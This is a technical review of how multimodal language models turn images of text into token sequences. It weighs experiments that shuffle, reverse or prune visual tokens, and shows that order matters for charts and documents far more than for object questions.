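# Text reading in multimodal models when image tokens are shuffled or reversed

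## How an image of text becomes a sequence of tokens

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Such models transcribe street signs, answer questions about scanned forms and read values off charts, often without a separate program for optical character recognition (OCR), the older technique of converting pictures of letters into characters. The language model inside the system works only on sequences, so a picture enters it as a sequence of vectors in a fixed order, placed among the words of the prompt.

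*Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports that shuffling the image tokens at random barely changed scores on several tests of object and scene recognition, but lowered scores on a chart benchmark by between a third and a half in two of the three models tested. Several competing explanations differ on which step between page and answer carries the order of the text. The evidence is strongest for charts, and researchers have published far less on letters, forms and other plain documents.

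### From page to visual tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, an open model that connects a vision encoder, a projector and a decoder in sequence. The model is old by the standards of the field, but its design is simple and much of the shuffling work uses it.

The vision encoder is a network that turns pieces of an image into vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses the pretrained encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The system scales the image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. This gives 336 / 14 = 24 patches along each side, or 24 × 24 = 576 patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the paper on the vision transformer, gives the general formula N = HW/P² for an image of height H and width W and patches of side P. CLIP's encoder is a vision transformer. Each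 patch holds 14 × 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 numbers, and a linear map converts these into a vector of 1,024 numbers.

The patches then form a line in raster order, left to right along the top row, then the next row down. This is the usual procedure for vision transformers, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it the same way. A line of vectors does not show where one row ends and the next begins, so the encoder adds to each vector a position embedding, a learned vector for its place in the line. The embeddings start out with no information about rows and columns but evidently acquire it in training. *Reading Images Like Texts* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduced LLaVA-1.5's position embeddings to two dimensions and found them arranged in distinct rows and columns.

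Across the encoder's 24 layers, each patch can draw information from every other patch, whether earlier or later in the sequence. The vector that comes out for a patch may therefore describe more than its original 14-pixel square. For example, the vector for a patch that contains half a letter can include information about the other half from a neighboring patch.

The projector is a much smaller network that maps each of these vectors into the input space of the language model. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for this, and LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the projector in one version of LLaVA-1.5 turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. It processes each vector separately and keeps them in the same order. Its outputs are the visual tokens, each of which represents one patch or,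 in some other models, a small block of patches.

The last component is the decoder, a language model, which in LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (Kim, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) writes the decoder's input as one sequence, with the system instructions first, then the visual tokens, then the user's question. The decoder generates the answer one token at a time, basing each token on everything before it. LLaVA's training first adjusts the projector alone, then the projector and decoder together. In both stages the decoder receives the visual tokens in raster order, so it is not trained on any other order.

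Kim and colleagues trained a LLaVA-style model and looked up the vocabulary entries closest to individual visual tokens at the decoder's input. The matches were mostly odd strings unrelated to the patch, and the similarity was low (a cosine of about 0.1). At the decoder's output, the same positions often yielded fitting words, such as "tail" and "belly" for parts of a cat. The visual tokens entering the decoder are therefore not like letters or words, and some of the conversion from picture to language happens inside the decoder, where the order of the tokens can make a difference.

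For an image of text, 576 tokens is not many. A printed line of 80 characters across 336 pixels leaves about four pixels per character, so a single patch covers about three characters. Newer models use more tokens. Liu and colleagues had already tried a high-resolution variant that splits the image into parts, encodes each separately, joins the results into one larger grid and adds the tokens of a shrunken copy of the whole image. LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the same family, has a base resolution of 384 pixels and 729 tokens, in a 27 by 27 grid. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL models, described by Wang, Bai and colleagues in *Qwen2-VL* (2024), use more tokens for larger images and merge each block of 2 by 2 patches into one token. A 224-pixel square has 16 × 16 = 256 patches, which become 64 visual tokens, plus two markers for the beginning and end of the image. According to *Not All Error Yields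 to Scale* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL merge patches in the same way.

### A receipt in six tokens

A toy case makes the effect of order easier to follow. Suppose a receipt reads "TOTAL 48" on one line and "TAX 8" on the next, and suppose the encoder divides it into two rows and three columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | TO | TAL | 48 |
| Row 2 | TA | X | 8 |

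The labels are shorthand for what each patch shows; the decoder receives six vectors. Three orders will recur:

- Raster: TO, TAL, 48, TA, X, 8
- Reversed: 8, X, TA, 48, TAL, TO
- Shuffled: TAL, TA, 8, TO, 48, X

Reversing the raster sequence keeps every pair of adjacent tokens adjacent but flips their order. TO and TAL are still next to each other, for example, but TAL now comes before TO. The letters within a token keep their order because the encoder processes each patch before the reversal, so TAL does not become LAT.

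The shuffled sequence loses both direction and adjacency. None of the five pairs that were adjacent in raster order is still adjacent. A random shuffle of six tokens would often leave at least one pair adjacent, but with 576 tokens, on average only about two of the 575 adjacent pairs stay adjacent and former neighbours are roughly 190 places apart.

On this receipt, raster order matches reading order, the order in which a person would read the text. On a two-column page the two orders differ, because raster order alternates between strips of the left column and strips of the right. Even on the receipt, some neighbouring patches are separated in the sequence. TA is directly below TO but comes three places after it. In LLaVA-1.5, a patch comes 24 places after the one directly above it.

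### How order enters the attention score

Order acts on the decoder through attention, the operation by which tokens take in information from one another. In each layer every token has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The query of one token meets the keys of the others, each meeting gives a score, and the token then takes in a weighted sum of the values, with more weight on higher scores. For a token in slot i of the sequence and another in slot j, the score is

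$$
s_{ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_i^{\top}\, R(p_j - p_i)\, k_j}{\sqrt{d}} & \text{if } j \le i \\[2ex] -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}
$$

and the weight that token i gives to token j is

$$
a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m} \exp(s_{im})}.
$$

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with d. The product of q and k measures how well the contents of the two tokens fit each other. The position number p is the index from which the decoder computes a token's position encoding. In an ordinary decoder, a token's position number is its slot in the sequence, so p_i = i. The formula doesn't require this, and some of the experiments use position numbers that differ from the slots.

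R is a rotation from rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE splits a query or key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane and rotates it about the origin by an angle proportional to the position number. Some pairs rotate quickly from one position to the next and others slowly. When a query at position p_i is compared with a key at position p_j, the shared rotation cancels, leaving only the difference p_j − p_i. Rotation doesn't change the vectors' lengths, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out, so position affects the score only through angles. Because the difference has a sign, a key one step back generally gives a different score from the same key one step ahead. A reversed sequence can therefore differ from the original even where tokens keep the same neighbours.

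The second line of the score is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Later tokens get a score of minus infinity, which becomes a weight of exactly zero. Without the mask and the rotation, token order does not affect the result, because a weighted sum is the same in whatever order its terms are added. *PaTH Attention* (2025) starts from this property, that attention by itself is permutation-invariant.

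When the receipt is read in raster order, TAL can attend to TO, the token just before it, but not to 48. In the reversed sequence, it can attend to 48, TA, X and 8, but not to TO. In the shuffled sequence, it comes first among the visual tokens and can attend to none of the others. The question comes after the image, so its words can attend to all six visual tokens in every case. Reordering the visual tokens changes their distances from the question and what information they can gather from one another.

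Kim and colleagues regard the mask among visual tokens as an artificial restriction, because an image has no order in time, and they build a variant in which all visual tokens can attend to each other. Their reasoning is convincing for photographs but less clearly applies to a line of print, where the letters do come in an order. Experiments are needed to tell whether the mask helps a model follow that order.

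Some models, including Qwen2-VL, number their tokens with multimodal RoPE (M-RoPE), which replaces the single position number with three, for time, row and column. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) describes M-RoPE as cutting each query and key into three chunks and rotating each chunk by one of these numbers. Visual tokens from one image share a time number and take their row and column from the grid, so their positions affect the attention score only through how many rows and columns apart they are. TO and TA, three steps apart under ordinary RoPE, are one row and no columns apart under M-RoPE. For text tokens the three numbers are equal, and M-RoPE reduces to ordinary RoPE. Text after an image continues from the highest number the image used, so a 24 by 24 grid advances the count by 24, compared with 576 under ordinary numbering. Qwen3-VL distributes the three components differently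 across the vector, a change that the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) justifies by performance on long videos. M-RoPE changes the position numbers but not the order of the slots, so the causal mask stays the same.

### Four ways to disturb the order

Papers use "shuffling" and "permutation" for several different operations. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues shuffle visual tokens, which they call "visual patch tokens". In the next, they shuffle "image patches", which is a different intervention.

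A token shuffle reorders the visual tokens after the vision encoder and projector but before the decoder. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shuffled tokens at this point in LLaVA-1.5, and Lee and colleagues did the same in three models. The vision encoder processes the intact image before the shuffle, so every patch has its proper neighbours and position embedding. The decoder then receives the same vectors in a different order. If it numbers its inputs by slot, as LLaVA-1.5 does, each vector also gets the position number of its new place, and both the attention mask and the distances between tokens follow the scrambled order.

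An experiment can also reorder the sequence while each token keeps its own position number. The encoder has again processed the intact image. In the decoder, TAL may come first, but it keeps position number 2 and its original distance to TO. Only the causal mask depends on the new order, so without a mask among the visual tokens, the reordering would have no effect. With M-RoPE, one has to check which intervention an experiment performed, because the row and column numbers come from the grid and do not automatically move with the vectors. If the code permutes only the vectors, each token gets the coordinates of some other patch. Permuting the coordinates along with the vectors preserves the geometry.

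The opposite approach keeps the tokens in raster order and changes only their position numbers. The encoder still processes the intact image and the decoder's mask stays the same, but the distances used in the attention score are different. Model designers routinely change position numbers for other reasons. *RIG-RoPE* (2026) cites V2PE, a method that gives visual tokens smaller steps between position numbers so that long inputs fit, and *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the assignment of coordinates to tokens as a separate design choice.

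In a patch shuffle, the experimenter cuts the image into tiles and rearranges them before the vision encoder processes it. The encoder then relates each tile to the wrong neighbours and gives it the position embedding for the wrong place, so the vectors it produces differ from those for the original image. The decoder receives these vectors in the usual raster order, but they describe a scrambled image. Lee and colleagues used grids of 2, 4, 8 and 14 tiles per side. On a 336-pixel image, the finest grid would give tiles 24 pixels wide, less than the width of two patches, and many cuts would run through words or single letters. A drop in score after a patch shuffle may come from the encoder, the decoder or both, so the result cannot establish how the decoder uses order.

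Applied to the receipt, the interventions look like this:

| Intervention | The vision encoder processed | Tokens in the decoder | Position numbers, slot by slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intact receipt | TO, TAL, 48, TA, X, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Token shuffle, numbers assigned afresh | Intact receipt | TAL, TA, 8, TO, 48, X | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Reordering, tokens keep their numbers | Intact receipt | TAL, TA, 8, TO, 48, X | 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5 |
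| Position numbers only | Intact receipt | TO, TAL, 48, TA, X, 8 | 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 |
| Patch shuffle | Rearranged receipt | Six different vectors, in the raster order of the rearranged picture | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

In the fourth row, each token has the position number it would receive in the token shuffle. TO, for example, moves to slot 4 in the shuffle, so it has the number 4 here. Changing only the numbers in this way reproduces the token shuffle's distances under the original mask, while reordering the tokens with their old numbers reproduces its mask with the original distances. An experimenter who ran both could tell whether the change in distances or the change in mask impairs text reading.

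### The benchmarks

How much shuffling can lower accuracy depends on what the questions require. Four benchmarks in this literature mainly test reading, and Kim and colleagues group them under "OCR & Chart". ChartQA's questions involve values, comparisons and simple calculations from charts; 9,608 were written by people and 23,111 were generated from chart summaries. DocVQA's questions are about scanned pages such as letters, forms and reports, and TextVQA's are about text in photographs, for instance on signs and packaging. OCRBench's tasks range from recognising a single word to extracting entries from a document.

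MathVista and AI2D test reading together with other skills. MathVista has 6,141 math problems from 31 datasets, all of which depend on figures such as charts, geometric drawings and puzzles. AI2D has multiple-choice questions about labelled science diagrams, so a model that cannot read the labels still gets some right by chance.

The remaining three benchmarks require little or no reading. MMVP has 300 multiple-choice questions about 150 pairs of images, covering plain visual facts such as orientation, number and viewpoint. POPE consists only of questions about whether a named object is in the picture, and guessing gets about half of the answers right. GQA has short-answer questions about the objects in photographs, their properties and their relations, and LLaVA-1.5's training data included GQA's training images.

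## What the shuffling and reversal experiments measured

Most of the evidence on shuffled visual tokens comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested three open models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B) on ten benchmarks. They tested each model with the visual tokens in raster order and again with the tokens randomly shuffled. They ran the experiment five times, without retraining the models.

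The three models differ in ways that affect the result. LLaVA-NeXT keeps the CLIP encoder and Vicuna decoder of LLaVA-1.5 but takes images at four times the resolution. LLaVA-OneVision uses SigLIP as its encoder and Qwen2 as its decoder. The instruction data for LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision included charts, diagrams and mathematical figures, while the data for LLaVA-1.5 did not.

### Charts against the other benchmarks

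Each cell in the table gives the score in raster order, the score after the shuffle and, in brackets, the share of the original score that remained.

| Benchmark | Content | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Values and comparisons in charts | 16.92 → 14.08 (83%) | 66.06 → 34.55 (52%) | 93.52 → 58.26 (62%) |
| MathVista | Maths problems with figures | 24.70 → 21.20 (86%) | 32.00 → 21.70 (68%) | 61.80 → 53.50 (87%) |
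| MM-Vet | Open questions on mixed skills, including OCR | 31.50 → 30.40 (97%) | 43.50 → 43.40 (100%) | 57.80 → 47.60 (82%) |
| AI2D | Labelled science diagrams | 53.34 → 52.69 (99%) | 64.02 → 64.02 (100%) | 81.25 → 75.58 (93%) |
| SQA-IMG | Multiple-choice science questions with pictures | 65.59 → 65.44 (100%) | 62.12 → 62.12 (100%) | 94.00 → 89.24 (95%) |
| MMStar | Questions chosen because they need the image | 34.20 → 33.33 (97%) | 37.80 → 36.87 (98%) | 59.87 → 54.93 (92%) |
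| LLaVA-W | 60 questions on 24 varied images | 67.50 → 66.20 (98%) | 75.50 → 75.80 (100%) | 87.40 → 82.30 (94%) |
| MMVP | Plain visual facts | 34.67 → 36.00 (104%) | 36.67 → 37.33 (102%) | 60.67 → 59.33 (98%) |
| Q-Bench | Sharpness, colour, distortion | 59.73 → 59.60 (100%) | 63.55 → 62.54 (98%) | 77.26 → 76.99 (100%) |
| MME | Yes-or-no questions, scored in points | 1850.07 → 1874.60 (101%) | 1874.42 → 1890.19 (101%) | 1982.5 → 1964.3 (99%) |

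On ChartQA, LLaVA-NeXT lost 31.51 points and LLaVA-OneVision lost 35.26. On MMVP, LLaVA-NeXT gained 0.67 points and LLaVA-OneVision lost 1.33, equivalent to one or two of the benchmark's 150 image pairs. The results on MathVista, which contains charts among other figures, were in between. LLaVA-NeXT lost about a third of its score and the other two models lost about a seventh.

AI2D is harder to interpret. Its diagrams carry printed labels, and LLaVA-NeXT's score did not change at all, but this is weak evidence that the labels stayed readable after the shuffle. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues blacked out 50 to 70% of the patches in AI2D images, and the models could still answer some of the questions. Lee and colleagues suspected that the multiple-choice format was responsible. MM-Vet has 218 questions and combines recognition, knowledge, OCR, spatial awareness, writing and arithmetic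 in one score, so LLaVA-OneVision's loss of 10.20 points could come from the reading questions or from any of the others.

The contrast between charts and everything else is clearest in LLaVA-NeXT. With shuffled tokens, LLaVA-OneVision also lost around five points each on AI2D, SQA-IMG, MMStar and LLaVA-W. Lee and colleagues noted that this model has many visual tokens, 729 by their count. The token count probably doesn't fully explain these wider losses, because LLaVA-NeXT can have more. In *AnchorPrune*, a paper on dropping visual tokens to save computation, Oh and Kim (2026) gave LLaVA-NeXT 2,880 tokens for a single 672-pixel image.

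### How the average hid the chart result

Lee and colleagues, however, concluded from their table that such models are "permutation invariant", meaning that the order of the visual tokens makes little difference. They supported this with the average change per model. LLaVA-NeXT's average drop was only 2.71 points, although it lost nearly half of its chart score.

ChartQA is one of ten benchmarks, so averaging shrinks its loss to a tenth. MME offsets more of that loss because its scale is much larger. Most of the benchmarks have a maximum of 100, but the models' MME totals are close to 1,900. LLaVA-NeXT's MME total rose by 15.78 points after the shuffle, which is less than one per cent, but the gain was averaged without rescaling and cancelled half of the loss on ChartQA. Without MME, the average drop is 4.76 points. ChartQA and MathVista account for nearly all of it, and the average drop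 on the remaining seven benchmarks is 0.15 points.

LLaVA-OneVision lost 9.40 points on average, or 8.42 points with MME excluded. With both MME and ChartQA excluded, it still lost an average of 5.07 points.

Some of the paper's summary figures are inconsistent. The average drop for LLaVA-1.5 is 0.19 points in the introduction but 0.59 in the table. Neither matches the average of the ten changes in the table, which is a gain of 1.53 points with MME and a drop of 1.02 without it. The gap for LLaVA-NeXT is within 0 to 2% in the text but 2.71 in the table. LLaVA-NeXT also has the same score to two decimals before and after the shuffle on both AI2D and SQA-IMG, which is surprising because random reordering would normally change at least a few answers. These problems don't change the ChartQA figures, but they make an independent replication more desirable.

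LLaVA-OneVision's ChartQA baseline also needs confirmation. Its score of 93.52 is very high for a model of this size and date, and nearly 28 points above LLaVA-NeXT's. Lee and colleagues computed all their baselines with their own toolkit, which they adapted from UniBench's code. A lenient rule for matching answers could raise the score, and so could a test set of mostly machine-generated questions, which tend to be easier than human-written ones. Until someone reconciles the score with the one in LLaVA-OneVision's own report, the 62% is best treated as approximate. The direction of the result is more certain, because lenient scoring alone would be unlikely to produce a 35-point gap if both conditions went through the same toolkit.

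### A model with little to lose

LLaVA-1.5, the oldest model, lost only 2.84 points on ChartQA when its image tokens were shuffled. This is more likely a floor effect than a sign that it copes best with shuffling, because it scored only 16.92 in raster order and had little to lose. The low score is not specific to one toolkit, since Oh and Kim measured 18.2 for the same model. They also found only 21.5 on DocVQA.

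A model can score above zero without reading the text, because some answers don't require it. Suppose, for illustration, that every model earns 12 points on ChartQA by guessing or from general knowledge. Reading would then account for 4.92 of LLaVA-1.5's points, of which 2.08 survived the shuffle, and for 54.06 of LLaVA-NeXT's, of which 22.55 survived. Both models would have lost about 58% of the points that depend on reading, although LLaVA-1.5's score fell by about 3 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by about 32. A modest number of correct answers that required no reading could therefore make LLaVA-1.5 look robust.

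A second experiment by Lee and colleagues, on MathVista rather than ChartQA, suggests how many such answers there can be. They had LLaVA-OneVision caption each picture, used an image generator to make a new picture from the caption, and asked the original question about the new picture. The generated charts had distorted shapes and lacked the detailed numbers, but LLaVA-1.5 still scored 22.9, compared with 24.7 on the real pictures. It often answered "1" to free-form questions, which works surprisingly well because many of them ask for the smallest value. Because so little of its score depended on the numbers in the picture, making those numbers unreadable by shuffling tokens could not lower the score much.

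LLaVA-NeXT's result in this experiment is puzzling because the model scored higher with generated pictures, which showed the wrong charts, than with the real pictures and shuffled tokens (27.7 versus 21.7). Unreadable text alone would not explain this. Perhaps the scrambled numbers led the model to wrong values where it would otherwise have guessed sensibly. The unfamiliar token order could also have disrupted the model in general, but that is hard to reconcile with its steady scores on most other benchmarks.

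### Benchmarks without text

Qi and colleagues applied the same kind of shuffle to LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested it on questions about photographs and simple spatial relations:

| Benchmark | Change in points | Raster order → shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | −2.74 | 61.36 → 58.62 |
| VQAv2 (general questions about photographs) | −0.85 | 78.2 → 77.35 |
| CV-Bench 2D (includes left–right and above–below questions) | −0.33 | 56.59 → 56.26 |
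| POPE | −0.2 | 87.3 → 87.1 |

The small drops were taken as a sign that the model treats an image as a bag of tokens. None of the four benchmarks tests reading, so the result does not extend to text. Adding ChartQA would not have helped much, because LLaVA-1.5 scores low on it even with the image tokens in their original order.

Even for spatial relations, the size of the drop in accuracy depends on the benchmark. A model can often answer a question about a photograph from where objects usually appear, without using the layout of the image. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on LLaVA-1.5 in which shuffling the image tokens barely changed accuracy on CV-Bench but sharply lowered it on a synthetic benchmark without such shortcuts.

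Object questions also tend to have redundant evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* by removing visual tokens at random. They took the questions that a model answered correctly with all its visual tokens and repeated each one ten times with a different random selection of tokens. With 64 tokens left, more than 80% of the questions in POPE, MME and the general benchmark MMBench were "easy", with at least eight correct answers. In TextVQA, 48.49% were "hard", with at most three.

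They explain the pattern with a simple model. Let an image have M patches, of which N each contain enough evidence to answer the question, and keep B patches at random. The chance of keeping at least one useful patch is

$$
p_N = 1 - \frac{\binom{M-N}{B}}{\binom{M}{B}}.
$$

For LLaVA-1.5, with M = 576 and B = 64, a single useful patch survives 11% of the time. If a dog covers 20 patches and any one of them is enough to recognise it, the chance that at least one survives is 91%. Reading a printed number may require every patch it covers. If it covers three, the chance that all three survive is about 1 in 760.

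A token shuffle keeps every token, so these probabilities do not apply directly, but the same redundancy helps explain the steady scores on objects. If any of 20 tokens is enough to identify the dog, their positions and neighbors matter little. Order matters more for numbers, since 48 and 84 differ only in the order of their digits. When a number fits inside one patch, the shuffle leaves its digits in order but can still separate it from the label needed to interpret it.

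### The same 64 tokens in two orders

The closest published test for text outside charts is a small one in Oh and Kim's paper on AnchorPrune, their method for reducing the visual tokens to a fixed number. AnchorPrune first picks the tokens that score highest for the user's question, then adds others that are informative and different from those already chosen. This selection order has no fixed relation to the layout of the image, so the method sorts the tokens back into raster order before passing them to the decoder.

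Oh and Kim tested whether this sorting matters by giving the decoder the same 64 tokens in both orders. The TextVQA score matches their result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so that is the model they used.

| Order of the 64 tokens | MME-OCR | OCRBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection order | 132.5 | 26.9 | 55.5 |
| Raster order | 140.0 | 28.9 | 56.1 |
| Share kept in selection order | 95% | 93% | 99% |

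Raster order was better on all three benchmarks. Both versions contain the same tokens, so Oh and Kim attribute the gain to order alone, and the design supports that conclusion. However, the differences are small and reported without error ranges. MME-OCR is a small part of MME with yes-or-no questions, so a gap of 7.5 points may reflect only a few answers.

These losses of 1 to 7% are far smaller than the stronger models' losses on ChartQA. One reason may be that selection order is not random. Tokens from the same word may have similar scores for the question and end up close together, perhaps even in the right order, whereas a random shuffle would scatter them.

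Removing eight of every nine tokens also causes much of the damage to text reading, whatever order the remaining tokens are in. If the remaining 64 tokens were spread at random, a patch's right-hand neighbour would survive only about one time in nine. On the receipt from the previous section, TO might survive without TAL, and no sorting could restore the word TOTAL. AnchorPrune probably keeps more neighbours than random selection would, because it favours regions relevant to the question. Even so, raster order among the remaining tokens is a much poorer guide to the text than raster order among all 576.

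The floor effect applies here too, because an OCRBench score of 28.9 has less room to fall than LLaVA-NeXT's 66.06 on ChartQA. Comparing the two orders in a model that reads well, with all tokens present, would be more informative.

Some TextVQA set-ups also add the output of a separate OCR program to the prompt as text. The decoder can then pick the answer from a list of words without reading it from the image, so the order of the visual tokens hardly matters. Oh and Kim do not state whether their prompts included OCR text, but some of their other results would be consistent with it. When AnchorPrune cut LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens from 576 to 32, the model kept 93% of its TextVQA score but only 67% of its DocVQA score. With DivPrune, a rival method that picks varied tokens without regard to the question, it still kept 91% on TextVQA. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads text far better, kept 80% of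 its TextVQA score with a similar fraction of its tokens.

None of this proves that the prompts contained OCR text. Short words on signs may need few tokens, and LLaVA-1.5 may guess some answers from the rest of the scene. Still, the 0.6-point difference on TextVQA should carry little weight as evidence about reading until someone repeats the test with prompts known to contain only the question.

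### Rearranging or rotating the image

Lee and colleagues also ran a patch shuffle, which rearranges the image itself, on MMVP, MM-Vet, MathVista and AI2D. They plot the results as curves but give no table of scores, so only the general pattern is clear. LLaVA-OneVision was sensitive to the shuffle on MathVista and AI2D. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT were largely insensitive, with minimal losses on MathVista.

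For LLaVA-1.5 the floor effect would again account for this. The result for LLaVA-NeXT is harder to explain, because the token shuffle lowered its MathVista score by a third. One possible explanation is that a patch shuffle leaves short stretches of text intact. On a grid of 24 by 24 patches, cutting the image into two tiles per side makes each tile 12 patches wide. Even with eight tiles per side, three patches in a row stay together and enter the decoder one after another. A token shuffle separates nearly all neighboring patches. Only the finest patch shuffle, with 14 tiles per side, breaks up the text to a similar degree. Applying both kinds of shuffle to ChartQA, the benchmark with the largest known effect, would test this directly, but the patch shuffle was run on four other benchmarks.

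Rotating an image is a milder change. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) rotated images by 30 degrees in each direction and enlarged the canvas so nothing was cut off. They also shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels, with the part pushed off one edge reappearing at the other. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer. SeedBench is a broad benchmark on scenes, objects and actions.

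| Change to the image | DocVQA | TextVQA | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation: images with at least one changed answer | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Rotation: changed answers among all rotated copies | 13% | 11% | 7% |
| Sideways shift: images with at least one changed answer | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| Sideways shift: changed answers among all shifted copies | 7% | 12% | 8% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that rotation especially affects benchmarks with a lot of text. The comparison with sideways shifts supports this for DocVQA but not clearly for TextVQA. Each image had two rotated copies and eight shifted ones, so it is fairer to compare the share of all copies that changed the answer. On DocVQA, a rotated copy changed the answer about twice as often as a shifted one. On TextVQA and SeedBench, rotation was no worse than a shift of a few pixels. Text in photographs often appears at an angle,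 while scanned pages are usually straight, which may be why rotation affects DocVQA more.

These percentages are the share of answers that changed. Some of those changes will have corrected a wrong answer, so 26% does not mean a 26-point drop in accuracy.

Rotation affects token order. A line of print tilted by 30 degrees shifts by one row of patches for every 1.7 patches it crosses horizontally, so raster order splits it into short pieces separated by patches from other lines. But the encoder also receives tilted letters, which may be harder to recognise regardless of token order, so rotation cannot isolate the effect of order in the decoder.

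### Newer models and the missing test on documents

Experiments show the collapse after a token shuffle for charts, but for documents it is only inferred. Searches found no tests of a full token shuffle or token reversal on DocVQA, OCRBench or plain transcription, either for the LLaVA models or for the Qwen-VL and InternVL models of 2025 and 2026.

The closest experiment on the newer models used left–right questions from CV-Bench. Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the visual tokens within each row but kept each token's original position number. For the receipt, the decoder would receive the tokens in the order 48, TAL, TO, 8, X, TA. This changes only the effect of the causal mask, so it is a narrower intervention than the token shuffle on ChartQA. They counted how many answers changed among the questions that the model had answered correctly for both the original image and its mirror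 image.

Reversing the image tokens within each row changed only 2.3 to 2.9% of answers in two Qwen2.5-VL models, 2.0% in InternVL3-2B and 0.3% in Qwen3-VL-4B. For Qwen2.5-VL, Cui and colleagues added two controls that should not affect left and right in particular. Reversing the order of the rows changed 3.7 to 4.4% of answers, and reading the grid column by column instead of row by row changed 3.1 to 3.9%. In these models, the within-row reversal therefore had no more effect than either control.

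Order mattered more when InternVL3-2B received an image in separately encoded pieces. Splitting each image into two side-by-side tiles lowered its left–right accuracy from 73.1% to 66.7%, and swapping the tiles lowered it further. This could be relevant to documents, since several models split large pages into tiles. But asking which of two objects is on the left allows only two answers and requires no reading, while transcribing a line requires producing every word in order, so swapping even two words is an error.

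Some of the evidence on documents comes from language models that receive a page as text. *Analyzing the Efficacy of an LLM-Only Approach for Image-based Document Question Answering* (2023) uses an OCR program to extract the words and a language model to answer questions from them. The researchers shuffled the reading order of the extracted text and fine-tuned the model on the result. Shuffling affected InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, more than the other datasets they compared. Text order also mattered more when the model received longer passages. On DocVQA, a simple page scan they designed to order the text did better than the OCR pipeline's standard order.

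The order of words therefore affects document questions even when a model has been trained on shuffled text. The analogy with visual tokens is imperfect because OCR delivers characters that the language model can use directly, while a visual token may hold part of a letter, several letters or white space. Shuffling visual tokens could do more harm than shuffling words, because it also separates the parts of words, or less, if the vision encoder has already put information about neighbouring letters into each token.

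A current model would make a better test than LLaVA-1.5, as Oh and Kim's pruning results show. With all 1,296 visual tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 94.3 on DocVQA, high enough for a large drop to be measurable. With 64 tokens in raster order, it kept 33% of that score, compared with 89% of its full-token score on AI2D and 91% on the English version of MMBench. Document questions evidently depend on many specific tokens. Shuffling all 1,296 tokens without removing any would show how much of the 94.3 depends on their order.

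## The view that the model treats an image as an unordered set

The simplest explanation for the contrast between charts and photographs is that the decoder treats an image as a bag of tokens, using which visual tokens are present but making little use of their order. Most questions about objects can be answered without the order, so shuffling the tokens has little effect on them. Reading text does depend on order, because the same pieces in another order make a different text. Qi and colleagues argue for a version of this view, and Lee and colleagues come close to it when they call their models permutation invariant.

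The view is about what a model learns to do, since the causal mask and RoPE make any decoder's computation depend somewhat on order. Lee and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat images this way because of the training signal, which comes mainly from the text of the answer. If they are right, a decoder would learn to use the order of visual tokens only as far as the answers in its training data depend on that order, and answers about photographs seldom do.

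### What a set of tokens determines

A function f of n tokens ignores order if, for every reordering π,

$$
f(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(n)}) = f(x_1, \dots, x_n).
$$

Such a function depends only on the set of tokens (strictly a multiset, since the same token can occur twice). An object label can be a function of this kind. Let g(x) be 1 if token x contains enough evidence of a dog and 0 if it doesn't. Then the answer to "Is there a dog?" is

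$$
\max_i \; g(x_i),
$$

which is the same in any order.

Some evidence suggests that a few separate tokens encode an object's label. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared visual tokens with the entries in the decoder's input vocabulary, using photographs in which annotators had drawn a box around each object. At the decoder's input, only about 2% of the tokens inside a box matched the object's label, and the share levelled off at around 10% after the seventh layer. A model that needs only one or two such tokens can use them wherever they appear in the sequence.

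Fan and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with attention among the visual tokens switched off in the decoder. The question and answer tokens could still attend to the visual tokens.

| Type of task | Normal | No attention among visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Hallucination tests, including POPE | 61.1 | 62.0 |
| Reading (TextVQA, OCRBench, DocVQA) | 36.9 | 35.4 |
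| Locating a described object | 54.0 | 37.2 |

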